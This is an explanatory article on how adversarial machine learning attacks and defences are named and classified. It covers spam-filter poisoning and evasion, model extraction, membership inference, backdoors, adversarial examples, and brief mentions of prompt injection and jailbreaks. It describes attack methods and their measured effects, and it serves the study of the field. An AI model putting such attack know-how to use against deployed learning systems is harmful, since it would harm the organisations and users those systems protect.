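# The terminology of adversarial machine learning: how attacks and defences are named and classified

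## Attacks on learning systems and what a taxonomy has to decide

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against those attacks. It is narrower than computer security. It includes recovering a model by sending it thousands of questions and studying the answers, because this exploits the way the model learned, but not breaking into a server and copying the model, which is ordinary theft. The early targets were spam filters and intrusion detectors, followed by image classifiers and language models.

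Researchers have named attacks faster than they have agreed on the names. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026), an audit of attacks on large language models, counts 2,521 distinct groups of attacks, excluding those that happen during training. Agreement matters because a reader can compare two claims of resistance to "poisoning" only if the word means the same thing in both. A taxonomy sorts attacks or defences into classes along stated dimensions, which ought to help, but its makers first have to decide which facts about an attack matter. A spam filter is simple enough to illustrate these choices.

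### How a spam filter learns

A spam filter is a classifier, a program that assigns each input to one of a few classes. In the training stage, an algorithm computes the numbers that make up the model from messages that people have labelled as spam or "ham" (legitimate mail). In the deployment stage, the model scores new, unlabelled mail.

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, set out the arithmetic of one popular filter, SpamBayes. It splits each message into words and other tokens and gives every token *w* a raw score:

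P(w) = N_H · N_S(w) / (N_H · N_S(w) + N_S · N_H(w))

Here N_S and N_H are the numbers of spam and ham messages in the training set, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) are the numbers of each that contain *w*. With 1,000 messages of each kind, a word that occurs in 90 spam messages and 10 ham messages scores 0.9. The filter then moves the score of a rare word towards a preset value, because one or two occurrences are weak evidence. To classify a new message, it combines the scores of the most informative tokens into a single number between 0 and 1. By default, it labels a message ham if the number is at or below 0.15, spam if it is above 0.9, and "unsure" otherwise.

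Mail changes over time, so an organisation retrains its filter, perhaps every week, on the mail it has received. Anyone who can send the organisation a message can therefore write some of the filter's training data.

### Four attacks on the filter

Evasion means changing an input at deployment time so that the model handles it wrongly. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, studied filters that amount to a list of word weights and a threshold. They padded spam with words typical of legitimate mail, which left the filter's weights unchanged. An attacker with no feedback from the filter needed 150 words or fewer to get half of the blocked spam through, while one who could send it test messages needed 30. These filters were strict, blocking 10% of legitimate mail. In a brief trial, filters that blocked 5% were easier to fool.

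Poisoning means interfering with training data, or with the model, so that the resulting model misbehaves. Nelson and colleagues trained the spam filter SpamBayes on messages that each contained an entire English dictionary of 98,568 words. The messages were correctly labelled as spam, so ordinary words acquired higher spam scores and the retrained filter began to block legitimate mail. About 100 such messages in a training set of 10,000 made the filter useless. That 1% share understates the attacker's effort because each message is huge. At 2%, the attack messages held about seven times as many tokens as the whole original training set.

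Model extraction means recovering a model's parameters, architecture or behaviour, usually by querying it. MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634*, an entry in the public register of software vulnerabilities, describes how an outsider could collect the scores that the security firm Proofpoint put in email headers, use them to build a copycat model, and then use that model to write malicious mail that scored well. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) adds that the scoring engine commonly works alongside another scoring service. A spammer who tests which single words tip a borderline message into the inbox is also recovering some of the filter's weights.

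Membership inference means deciding whether a given record was in a model's training data. Suppose a rival wants to know whether a letter containing an unusual code name passed through a company's mail, and can obtain scores from the company's filter. If the filter gives unknown words a preset value of 0.5, weighted as one sighting, a code name absent from its training data scores 0.5, while one that appeared there once, in a legitimate message, scores 0.25. The letter will therefore look more legitimate if the filter has trained on it. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, describes the usual general method. The attacker trains "shadow" models, knowing which records each was trained on, then trains a further model to recognise how outputs differ between records inside and outside the training set.

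### The dimensions for sorting attacks

A threat model is a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Most taxonomies sort attacks by some part of the threat model and by the stage at which the attack happens.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy and glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides attacks by stage into training-time and deployment-time attacks. Stage seems the easiest dimension, although the dictionary mail is a slightly awkward fit because the attacker only sends messages to a filter in use and waits for somebody to retrain it.

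Taxonomies usually classify an attacker's goals by the three properties that computer security protects. An attack on integrity makes the system produce wrong outputs that suit the attacker, an attack on availability stops other people from using it, and an attack on confidentiality leaks information. Researchers in adversarial machine learning tend to call confidentiality "privacy", even when the secret is a company's model rather than anyone's personal data.

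Taxonomies can share the three words and still classify attacks differently. Nelson and colleagues also tried a "focused" attack, in which a contractor sends spam full of a competitor's company and product names so that the filter will block the competitor's bid. They classify it as an availability attack because they count any blocking of legitimate mail as an availability violation, whereas Vassilev and colleagues use integrity for poisoning that changes the outcome for a few chosen inputs.

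Capability covers what the attacker can access or control: the training data, the model, the inputs at deployment time, the source code, or only the answers to queries. Restrictions matter as much as powers. For example, a spammer writes the body of a message but does not choose its training label. Vassilev and colleagues list this restriction, "label limit", among the attacker's six capabilities, although it describes something the attacker cannot do.

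The field has three labels for how much an attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, which for SpamBayes would mean the word scores, the thresholds and the training mail. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about how the system works inside, though he may be able to send messages and see what happens to them. A grey-box attacker is anywhere in between. He might know that the filter is SpamBayes, for example, but not have its training mail. Authors differ on where one label ends and the next begins.

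The labels also leave out what an attacker knows about the victim, which can matter more. Nelson and colleagues show that the dictionary attack and the focused attack solve one and the same problem: choose the attack message **a** that maximises the expected spam score of the victim's next legitimate message **m**,

max over **a** of E[ I_a(m) ], with **m** drawn from a distribution **p**,

where I_a(m) is the score of **m** after training on **a**, and **p** represents the attacker's beliefs about the victim's mail. If he knows nothing, the best message contains every word in the language. If he knows exactly what is coming, the words of that one message are enough. Partial knowledge goes a long way: with 300 attack messages added to an inbox of 5,000, an attacker who guessed 30% of the target's words changed the classification of 60% of the targets.

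The two attacks also differ in the remaining dimension, aim. The focused attack is targeted because it harms one kind of message, while the dictionary attack is indiscriminate.

| Attack on the filter | Stage | Goal | Capability | Knowledge of the filter | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good words, no feedback | Deployment | Integrity | Write message text | Black-box | Indiscriminate |
| Dictionary mail | Training | Availability | Add training messages, not choose labels | Black-box | Indiscriminate |
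| Copy built from header scores | Deployment | Confidentiality | Collect scores | Black-box | Hardly applies |
| Membership inference | Deployment | Confidentiality | Obtain scores | Black-box | One record |

Neither stage nor goal separates all four rows, and the aim column fits badly when the attacker wants information rather than an error. Anyone building a taxonomy therefore has to choose which column comes first, and the choice has drawbacks. NIST's scheme divides attacks by type of system and then by the attacker's goal, so "model poisoning" appears under three different identifiers, as Kiribuchi and colleagues point out. They sort by technique instead and list the harms separately.

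### Taxonomies, glossaries and catalogues

A taxonomy is meant to classify attacks, including ones nobody has tried yet, so some of its classes can reasonably be empty. The taxonomy in *Talk is (Not) Cheap* has 507 classes, of which 106 are placeholders. A taxonomy fails if an attack fits none of its classes, or fits several that were meant to be mutually exclusive.

A glossary fixes the meaning of words so that the buyer and seller of a security test know what they have agreed to. Its entries can overlap without harm, but treating two different things as equivalent can cause confusion. For example, the NIST glossary defines a trojan as a malicious modification to a model, but also allows the word to mean "backdoor pattern", which it defines as a change to a data sample.

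People who defend running systems instead need a record of what attackers do. MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, built ATLAS for them, a "living knowledge base" of tactics (what attackers are trying to achieve) and techniques (how they go about it). It includes techniques based on real attacks and realistic demonstrations. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, call it "definitive", a strong word for such a collection. In 2025 Kiribuchi and colleagues listed several attacks missing from ATLAS, including property inference, which recovers overall statistics of the training data. These gaps would be omissions in a taxonomy, but because ATLAS catalogues observed behaviour, they may only mean that nobody had yet reported a convincing case.

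### Four faults in the names

Terminology can go wrong in a few recurring ways, and the least harmful is having several names for one thing. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) groups model extraction, the reconstruction of training data and membership inference as "oracle attacks", while NIST calls the same group privacy attacks. A reader who searches for one name will miss work filed under the other, but the difference in names will not lead them to a false conclusion.

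Using one name for several things is worse. Lowd and Meek use "dictionary attack" for adding random dictionary words to a spam message to get it past a filter, and they found that the added words made a message look more like spam. Nelson and colleagues use the same phrase for corrupting a spam filter's training with a whole dictionary, and they found that this badly damaged the filter. Someone who knew only the phrase would think the two results contradicted each other, although the first concerns evasion and the second poisoning.

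Some lists of attacks treat means and effects as separate classes. "Prompt injection" refers to a means, in which untrusted text joins a trusted prompt and changes what a language model does, while "jailbreak" refers to the effect of getting past the restrictions on the model's outputs. Kiribuchi and colleagues observe that the two words often refer to the same attack. They keep only "prompt injection" as a class and list bypassing safeguards as one of its possible impacts. Counting incidents under both headings risks counting some of them twice.

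Some terms also widen in scope over time. NIST's 2025 glossary confines poisoning to the training stage. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) credits NIST with a definition of data poisoning that covers "training or inference data", where "inference" means running a finished model. The wider definition suits the paper's subject, a system that looks up documents before it answers. An attacker who plants a false document in the store it consults can make the system go wrong without any retraining. It is debatable whether this counts as poisoning, but screening the training data will not prevent it.

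### Why the four familiar families overlap

The terms evasion, poisoning, extraction and inference classify attacks by three criteria. Poisoning mainly describes the stage of the attack, because the attacker reaches the model through its training. Evasion describes an effect, that something got past the model. Extraction and inference describe what the attacker takes, which is a model in extraction and a fact about the training data in inference.

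An attack can therefore fit two of the names. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, tested an attack on a spam filter that retrained itself on all incoming mail. He flooded it with one-word spam messages, each containing a different random string of eight letters, which diluted the filter's word database and lowered the probability attached to every genuine spam word. It took 341,700 of these messages to get 101 of 3,417 real spam messages delivered, so the attack was hardly practical. It was poisoning by stage, because it acted through training, and evasion by effect, because it was meant to get spam past the filter. The overlap caused no difficulty in 2006, because Graham-Cumming used "poisoning" for any trick with added words, including good-word padding that never touches the training data.

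Backdoors show the overlap between attack types more clearly. A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when an input contains a chosen trigger. The attacker usually acts at both stages, corrupting the training data first and presenting the trigger later. *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS* (2025) describes backdoors as a combination of poisoning and evasion. *Divided We Fall* (2025), however, says that an attack belongs to one of four types: evasion, poisoning, backdoor or physical layer. An attack that uses a sticker on a road sign to trigger a backdoor in a car's camera system could fit all four.

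Terms for extraction attacks are also used inconsistently. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) uses "model extraction" for both copying a model and extracting its training data, although the model and the data may belong to different people, who would suffer different losses.

One solution is to build each name from the dimensions themselves. *FRAME* (2025), a framework for assessing the risk of such attacks, has entries like "Black-Box Interactive Decision-Based Model Extraction Attack (Using Surrogate Data)". A reader can learn from the name alone that the attacker cannot see inside the model, can query it, receives only its decisions and works with substitute data. Few people will use such a long name in conversation, and its core term, "model extraction", still has to be defined first.

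## 2004–2012: the first taxonomies, built for spam filters and intrusion detection

In 2006, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed a scheme that named attacks by their dimensions, as FRAME does, with spam filters and intrusion detectors in mind. Two earlier papers had already described evasion in precise mathematical terms, one from the defender's side and one from the attacker's.

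### Evasion as a game and as a search

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models spam filtering as a game between a spammer and a defender. According to *Security Matters* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2018), the motive was that spammers kept changing their messages and engineers kept rebuilding their filters by hand. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) explains that the spammer incurs a known cost for each message feature he changes, the defender incurs a known cost for each feature he measures, and each side has a known cost for every outcome. The spammer makes the changes that minimise his expected cost. The defender adjusts his filter to allow for the chance that a harmless-looking message is spam that the spammer has edited in the best possible way, so he treats a message as suspect if it is one low-cost edit away from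 obvious spam.

The correction depends on the spammer playing optimally against the original filter rather than the corrected one. Barreno and colleagues note that if spammers don't alter their messages, the corrected filter misclassifies some messages that the original classified correctly.

Lowd and Meek took the attacker's side in *Adversarial Learning* (2005), a separate paper from their study of good words. Their attacker knows which features the filter uses, has one message that it blocks and one that it accepts, and can send test messages. Each possible message *x* has a cost *a*(*x*) to him, because spam without its sales pitch may reach the inbox but sells little. He wants to

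minimise *a*(*x*) over all *x* with *f*(*x*) = 0,

where *f*(*x*) = 0 means that the filter accepts *x*. Lowd and Meek called this "adversarial classifier reverse engineering". They asked for which classifiers an algorithm can find the cheapest accepted message with a number of queries that grows only polynomially, and proved that linear classifiers (a list of weights and a threshold) are among them if the attacker's costs are also linear, with some minor restrictions.

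The proof is less informative about real spammers than it seems. In *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2011), which shares its title with NIST's later taxonomy, Huang, Joseph and colleagues point out that even a polynomial number of queries may be too many when the features are hundreds of thousands of words. On the other hand, a spammer doesn't need the lowest-cost message, only one whose cost is low enough.

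The two papers also made the field's name confusing. Lowd and Meek used "adversarial learning" for something the attacker does, whereas Huang and colleagues defined "adversarial machine learning" as the study of learning techniques that work against an opponent. Li and colleagues remark that the two definitions look like opposites. The difference had gone by 2021, when Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues used the terms as synonyms in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain*.

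### Three axes

In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), Barreno, Nelson and colleagues considered more than evasion attacks. They classified attacks by whether they influence training, what harm they do, and how narrow a set of inputs the attacker wants the system to get wrong. Huang and colleagues added another kind of harm in 2011.

| Axis | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | Causative | The attacker alters training through the training data |
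| | Exploratory | The attacker leaves training alone and works on the trained model |
| Security violation | Integrity | The system accepts hostile input (false negatives) |
| | Availability | The system makes so many errors, usually by blocking harmless input (false positives), that it denies service |
| | Privacy (from 2011) | The system gives away confidential information |
| Specificity | Targeted | The attacker cares about one input or a few |
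| | Indiscriminate | The attacker cares about a broad class of inputs |

The group's definitions changed between papers. In 2006 an availability attack could consist of both false negatives and false positives, so letting a flood of spam through a filter might count as both an integrity attack and an availability attack. The 2010 version tied availability mainly to false positives, which largely removed the overlap. The meaning of "exploratory" also changed, from discovering information about the learner in the 2006 paper to exploiting its misclassifications in 2010, but the 2011 paper returned to the earlier meaning.

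Barreno and colleagues gave the axes a formal role in 2010 by writing each attack as a game. In the exploratory game, the defender chooses a learning algorithm *H* and the attacker chooses a procedure *A*_E for producing test inputs. Training on a dataset *X* gives the classifier *f* = *H*(*X*). The attacker's procedure, which may use what he knows of *X* and *f*, then yields a set *E* of inputs *x* with true labels *y*, and the defender pays

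Σ *C*(*x*, *f*(*x*), *y*), summed over *E*.

In the causative game, the attacker also chooses a procedure *A*_T that shapes *X*. Influence therefore determines which moves are available, while the other two axes determine the cost function *C*. An integrity attack assigns high costs to false negatives, and an availability attack assigns them to false positives. These costs are concentrated on a few inputs in a targeted attack and spread over many in an indiscriminate one.

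### Eight cells, two without a real attack

Without privacy, the axes give eight classes. The table has one attack for each, drawn from the 2006 and 2010 papers.

| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Causative, targeted | Feed a traffic detector borderline data until it accepts one chosen intrusion | Send spam full of a rival's names so that the filter blocks the rival's bid |
| Causative, indiscriminate | Put a useless feature in every virus that a detector learns from, then release viruses without it | Send spam containing a whole dictionary so that the filter blocks ordinary mail |
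| Exploratory, targeted | Rewrite a known exploit so that its sequence of system calls looks normal | Fake intrusions from a legitimate host so that the system blocks that host (hypothetical) |
| Exploratory, indiscriminate | Add good words to several spam campaigns and see which get through | Send a filter masses of images that are slow to analyse (hypothetical) |

The virus example is the "red herring" attack, which Newsome and colleagues published in 2006. It targeted a detector that identified viruses by the features common to all its training examples. Because the useless feature appeared in every example, the detector treated it as necessary and missed viruses that lacked it.

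Barreno and colleagues worked out the attack on the traffic detector in their 2006 paper. The detector draws a sphere of fixed radius around the average of its training data and flags everything outside. It then retrains on whatever it has accepted. The attacker places data at the edge of the sphere, in the direction of the intrusion he wants it to accept, and each retraining drags the centre that way. If the detector starts with *N* ordinary data points and never discards any, moving the centre by *D* radii takes at least

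*N*(e^*D* − 1)

attack points. Starting from 1,000 ordinary points, that is about 1,700 for one radius and 6,400 for two. This favours the defender, even though the model lets the attacker supply all the new data. Its price, as Huang and colleagues observe, is that a detector which never forgets also adapts more and more slowly to honest changes in traffic.

The grid had few entries for exploratory availability attacks. The 2006 table has none for the indiscriminate version. In 2010 the indiscriminate and targeted versions each had one entry, the same study of denial-of-service attacks on the internet, which don't require the target to be a learning system. Barreno and colleagues suspected that an attacker who wants to deny service but cannot influence training has easier ways to do it. They also supplied the two hypothetical entries.

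### The SpamBayes experiment

By 2008 spammers were already using exploratory integrity attacks. The Berkeley group thought causative attacks more interesting because only learning systems are vulnerable to them. Nelson and colleagues set out to provide examples for the taxonomy's causative availability categories with the dictionary attack and the focused attack on a competitor's bid.

The researchers drew sample inboxes from a public collection of 92,189 emails, 39,399 of them legitimate, based on mail from the energy company Enron. They added attack messages to the training mail, retrained SpamBayes and tested it on held-back legitimate mail. The attacker had little control over the headers and could not choose the training label. The lack of control over the label largely determined the attack's place in the taxonomy, because someone whose messages are always labelled spam can make innocent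 words look like spam, but would find it much harder to make spam words look legitimate.

Besides the English dictionary, the group tried the 90,000 most common words from Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, and simulated an ideal attack containing every possible token. The 2010 paper by Barreno and colleagues reports what happened to legitimate mail when the attacker controlled 1% of an inbox of about 1,000 messages, or about ten.

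| Attack | Labelled legitimate | Labelled unsure | Labelled spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 2.5% | 0% |
| English dictionary | 66% | 23% | 12% |
| Usenet words | 47% | 29% | 24% |
| Every token | 4.6% | 12% | 83% |

The Usenet list did more damage than the longer dictionary because it included the slang and misspellings that people use in email. The dictionary attack looks worse if the "unsure" messages in the middle column count as errors. The filter blocked 12% of legitimate mail outright, but failed to recognise about a third of it. Nelson and colleagues consider "unsure" nearly as harmful as "spam", since a user who has to check a folder of doubtful messages saves little time.

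The dictionary and focused attacks are both causative availability attacks, so only the specificity axis separates them. The group's defence shows why that distinction matters. It trains the filter with and without each new message, compares the two versions on mail with known labels, and rejects the message if accuracy drops sharply. This caught every dictionary message, but it caught only 7% of focused messages when the attacker had guessed a tenth of the target's words, and 25% when he had guessed them all. A focused message harms one future email, which may not resemble any of the test mail.

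### What the scheme separates and what it merges

Barreno and colleagues call their axes independent, and logically they are, since any combination describes a possible attack. But some axes sorted the literature better than others. Seven of the ten works in the 2010 table appear under both "targeted" and "indiscriminate", partly because some papers contain an attack of each kind.

The violation axis assumes a detector with a hostile class and a harmless class, so it can equate integrity violations with false negatives. When an image classifier mistakes a cat for a dog, the error is neither a false negative nor a false positive. Barreno and colleagues say that extending their analysis of errors beyond two classes is not straightforward. NIST later reused integrity and availability as attacker goals, but defines them differently.

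The scheme also has no axis for the attacker's knowledge. Huang and colleagues consider separately what the attacker knows about the learning algorithm, the features and the data, and they advise designers to assume that he knows the algorithm.

The most serious fault is in the "exploratory" class, which includes both fooling a model and stealing information from it. This grouping is understandable given the scheme's origins. Lowd and Meek's method for evading linear classifiers first estimates the classifier's weights, then uses them to find an accepted input that requires little change from the attacker's original. But Huang and colleagues report a result from their own group showing that evasion does not require stealing the model. If one of a classifier's two classes forms a convex region (one with no dents or holes), an attacker can search directly for an accepted input that requires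 nearly the smallest possible change, under suitable measures of change. The search takes polynomially many queries and does not reconstruct the boundary. An attacker may also copy a model only to own a copy, which causes no misclassification and therefore fits none of the scheme's eight cells.

The 2006 paper had warned that a classifier's boundary might reveal confidential training data, but its grid did not include this danger. In 2011, Huang and colleagues added privacy violations and combined them with both kinds of influence, exploratory and causative. In their exploratory example, the attacker knows every record in a database except one. For each possible value of the missing record, the attacker simulates the system's answers, then picks the value whose simulated answers best match the real ones. In a causative attack, the attacker plants records to make the system reveal others.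 However, Huang and colleagues define a privacy violation as harm to the secrecy or privacy of the system's users, so copying a company's model still fits badly. *SoK* (2016), a survey of the field, calls extracting the model an "oracle attack" and uses "exploratory" only for attacks that induce chosen outputs.

### From "causative" and "exploratory" to "poisoning" and "evasion"

The terms "poisoning" and "evasion" were used alongside "causative" and "exploratory" before replacing them. Huang and colleagues have chapters on causative and exploratory attacks but use the newer terms within them. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012), which dealt with another common type of classifier, lists the 2006 Berkeley paper among earlier studies of "poisoning attacks", although that paper had called its attack causative. Biggio's work on evasion followed in 2013. Rosenberg and colleagues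 list "evasion attacks" and "poisoning attacks" as keywords, and an article for practitioners from the publisher O'Reilly mentions "causative" only as another name for data poisoning.

"Poisoning" means roughly the same as "causative", since both refer to interference with training. "Evasion" covers only the exploratory attacks on integrity. The narrower term usefully separated evasion from theft, which had both been called "exploratory", but it left exploratory attacks on availability and privacy without a category.

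The newer terms, poisoning and evasion, can also overlap. The older ones cannot, because an attacker either influences training (causative, in the 2010 sense) or does not (exploratory). Graham-Cumming's flood of one-word spam was both poisoning and evasion. Huang and colleagues describe another case, against a detector that learns the normal patterns of traffic on a backbone network. The attacker adds junk traffic while the detector is learning, so that it later misses a denial-of-service attack. Increasing the average traffic on the links by 10% raised the share of missed attacks from 3.67% to 28%. This is a causative integrity attack in the old vocabulary and poisoning in the new one, but the graph of the results plots "evasion success".

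The term "poisoning" alone also leaves out the kind of harm. The junk traffic and the dictionary mail are both poisoning, but the first lets an attack through and the second blocks legitimate messages. Under the old scheme, an author had to state which harm an attack caused. The kind of harm also affects how likely the victim is to notice. People who stop receiving their mail may well switch the filter off, whereas a detector that misses an attack raises no alarm.

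## 2013–2018: adversarial examples, backdoors and new names for older attacks

In 2013 two groups published nearly the same attack under different names. One group studied malware detectors and called the attack "evasion". The other wanted to understand neural networks and called the altered inputs "adversarial examples". The second name became far better known, although researchers still disagree about what it covers.

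### Two versions of one attack

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 paper that they reposted in 2017, attacked programs that detect malicious PDF files. Two of the co-authors, Šrndić and Laskov, had reported that their most aggressive attack got only 0.025% of malicious files past a nonlinear detector. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a review of the field, recall wondering whether an attack built for nonlinear detectors would do better. Such a detector has no fixed list of weights to exploit, but the gradient of its score shows which small change to a file lowers the score fastest. The group followed the gradient to solve

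minimise *g*(*x*) over all *x* with *d*(*x*, *x*⁰) ≤ *d*_max,

where *g*(*x*) is the detector's score (zero or above means malicious), *x*⁰ is the original malicious file and *d*_max limits how far the attacker may change it. For PDFs the distance *d* counted added keywords, because an attacker can easily add objects to a PDF but may corrupt the file by removing them. With the detectors set to flag 0.5% of harmless files, five to ten added keywords almost always got a malicious file past a linear detector. Neural networks held out better, but mainly because their scores hardly changed far from the boundary, which left the attack with no direction to follow. The group got round this by adding a term that drew the file towards known legitimate files.

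Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, started from correctly classified images and solved

minimise ‖*r*‖₂ subject to *f*(*x* + *r*) = *l* and *x* + *r* ∈ [0, 1]^*m*,

where *x* is an image written as *m* pixel values, *r* is the change and *l* is a wrong label. An exact solution is hard to compute, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's loss for the label *l*, a measure of how far the network is from giving that label. They found a barely visible change for every image they tried. In one set of pictures, the network AlexNet labelled a variety of slightly altered photographs as ostriches. On handwritten digits, random noise that made the digits hardly readable still left accuracy at 51%, while changes a sixteenth as strong, if the attack chose them, reduced it to zero.

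Biggio and colleagues limited the size of the change and looked for the lowest score, whereas Szegedy and colleagues fixed the target label and looked for the smallest change. The two methods give different results even against a linear detector. Suppose the detector's weight vector has length 1, it flags files that score above 0, and a malicious file scores 2. The smallest change that evades detection moves the file a distance of just over 2, to a score just below 0. An attacker who can move the file up to 5 and wants the lowest score moves it the full distance, to a score of −3. If the defender then lowers the threshold to −1, the detector catches the first altered file but not the second.

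Biggio and Roli call it a misconception that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed. Minimal changes measure how sensitive a model is. In their view, a security test should limit how much the attacker can change an input, let the attacker use the whole limit, and plot how the error rate rises as the limit increases.

### Why two literatures formed

Biggio and colleagues studied malware because people were already trying to fool malware detectors. According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy and colleagues wanted to see what a network had learned, and expected that they would have to visibly change the object or background in an image to change the network's label for it. Changes too small to see were enough, which surprised researchers in computer vision, and Biggio and Roli counted more than 150 papers on the subject in two years. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014)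 noted that people often took the results for a flaw in deep networks (those with many layers), although linear classifiers have it too. People who thought the flaw was specific to deep networks had little reason to read research on spam filters.

In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli tried to correct the chronology. They date the field to 2004, with the work on spam by Dalvi and by Lowd and Meek, rather than to 2014, when Szegedy and colleagues' work began to attract wide attention. They list ideas that the newer literature rediscovered, such as attacking one's own copy of a model and then using the successful inputs against the original. They had a personal interest in this correction, since much of the overlooked work was Biggio's own. But in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) agree that the newer work on defences had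 mostly developed without close connections to the older field. One of them, Ian Goodfellow, had also co-written *Intriguing properties*.

The correction only partly succeeded. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) credits Szegedy and colleagues with both discovering the phenomenon and coining the term. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt, 2020) describes adversarial machine learning as a recent area that grew out of the contest over adversarial examples, although it bases its taxonomy partly on the Berkeley group's.

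Some of the new terms were also easy to confuse. Biggio and Roli report that some authors had begun to call poisoning samples "adversarial training examples" and evasion samples "adversarial test examples". But "adversarial training" is a defence, in which the defender trains a model on simulated evasion attacks so that it learns to resist them. "Adversarial training examples" could therefore mean either samples that sabotage a model or samples that harden it.

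### What makes an example adversarial

Biggio and Roli call the doctored spam of 2004 the first adversarial examples against linear spam filters. The term fits only if its definition allows visible changes, because anybody could see the added words.

The formula of Szegedy and colleagues requires a small change but sets no condition on whether humans can see it. They found that people could hardly see the changes, and they also described adversarial examples as the product of "imperceptibly small perturbations". Many later authors made this finding part of the definition. *When Not to Classify* (2017) goes further and defines test-time evasion itself as a change that humans cannot perceive, which would exclude the good-word attacks that the older literature called evasion.

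The measured size of a change also does not determine whether people can see it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that shifting a whole picture by one pixel is a subtle change to a person but, for most images, a large one by the usual measures of distance between pixels. Two altered images can also be equally far from the original by these measures while only one of them looks different.

Gilmer and colleagues adopt a much wider definition from earlier work by Goodfellow, under which an adversarial example is any input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. This includes spam images drawn from scratch rather than altered from existing ones. A misread photograph is an adversarial example only if an attacker made it to cause the error; otherwise it is an ordinary mistake. The definition suits security, where the victim cares about the harm, but it suits the original scientific puzzle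 less well, which was why such small changes to an input cause errors.

Machado and colleagues define adversarial images by their subtle perturbations, but their taxonomy includes a class for "visible perturbations" and another for pictures that people cannot recognise as anything. They also use "indistinguishable" for invisible changes that fail to fool the model. Gilmer and colleagues use the same word for a limit on the attacker, and an attack within that limit may well succeed.

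### What the attacker may submit

Gilmer and colleagues proposed specifying the attacker's "action space", the set of inputs the attacker is free to submit, instead of arguing over the size of the perturbation. They distinguished five types of action space.

| Action space | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | An input he did not choose, with changes that nobody can detect | No compelling case found |
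| Content-preserving perturbation | An input he did not choose, with any changes that keep its content | An illegal stream of a boxing match, cropped to get past a copyright detector |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that seems genuine to a person | An innocent-sounding advert that makes a voice assistant unlock a door |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content | Spam that still advertises, or malware that still runs |
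| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Whatever unlocks a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

An attacker often doesn't need to make changes invisible. For example, people watching a pirated boxing stream know that the picture is cropped and don't mind, because they want the pirate to succeed.

The class depends on the surroundings as well as the attack. Suppose a site has banned a group of people and has their faces in its camera system. If guards are watching for odd behaviour, the group can use any disguise that still looks like a normal face, and the attack is classed as non-suspicious. If there are no guards, they can wear anything, and the attacker is classed as unconstrained.

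Gilmer and colleagues found that well over fifty papers on defences used the same set of rules, in which the attacker receives a random input and may change it by at most a fixed distance. Of the five classes, the closest to these rules is the one for which they had no realistic example. Papers often justified the rules with the example of an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign to confuse self-driving cars. Gilmer and colleagues reply that the attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which always works and takes no knowledge of machine learning. They argue that a real attacker will usually use a noticeable attack if an unnoticeable one won't work. They allow that a less noticeable attack may last longer or be easier to deny, and that small changes are worth studying for reasons other than security.

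### Three formal definitions of success

Even people who agree on the permitted changes can disagree about when the attacker has won. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three definitions in the literature. Let *x* be the original input, *x*′ the altered one, *h* the classifier's label and *c* the true label. The attack succeeds if

- *h*(*x*′) ≠ *h*(*x*), under the "prediction change" definition: the classifier gives a new label;
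- *h*(*x*′) ≠ *c*(*x*), under the "corrupted instance" definition: the label is wrong for the original input;
- *h*(*x*′) ≠ *c*(*x*′), under the "error region" definition: the label is wrong for the altered input.

The three agree if the classifier classified *x* correctly and the change does not alter the true label. Both assumptions are reasonable for a photograph with invisible changes, but neither is guaranteed.

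A filter with two yes-or-no features is enough to distinguish them. Suppose a message is spam exactly when it contains an advert, but the filter blocks it only if it contains both an advert and the word "free". Each row below shows one change to a message.

| Original message | Change | Filter's label | True label | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
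| Advert, "free" | Remove "free" | Spam → ham | Spam → spam | Success | Success | Success |
| No advert, "free" | Add an advert | Ham → spam | Ham → spam | Success | Success | Failure |
| No advert, no "free" | Add an advert | Ham → ham | Ham → spam | Failure | Failure | Success |
| Advert, no "free" | Add "free" | Ham → spam | Spam → spam | Success | Failure | Failure |

Under two of the definitions, the second row counts as a successful attack even though the filter correctly blocks a message that has become spam. The third row doesn't count as one under those definitions, even though the filter lets new spam through.

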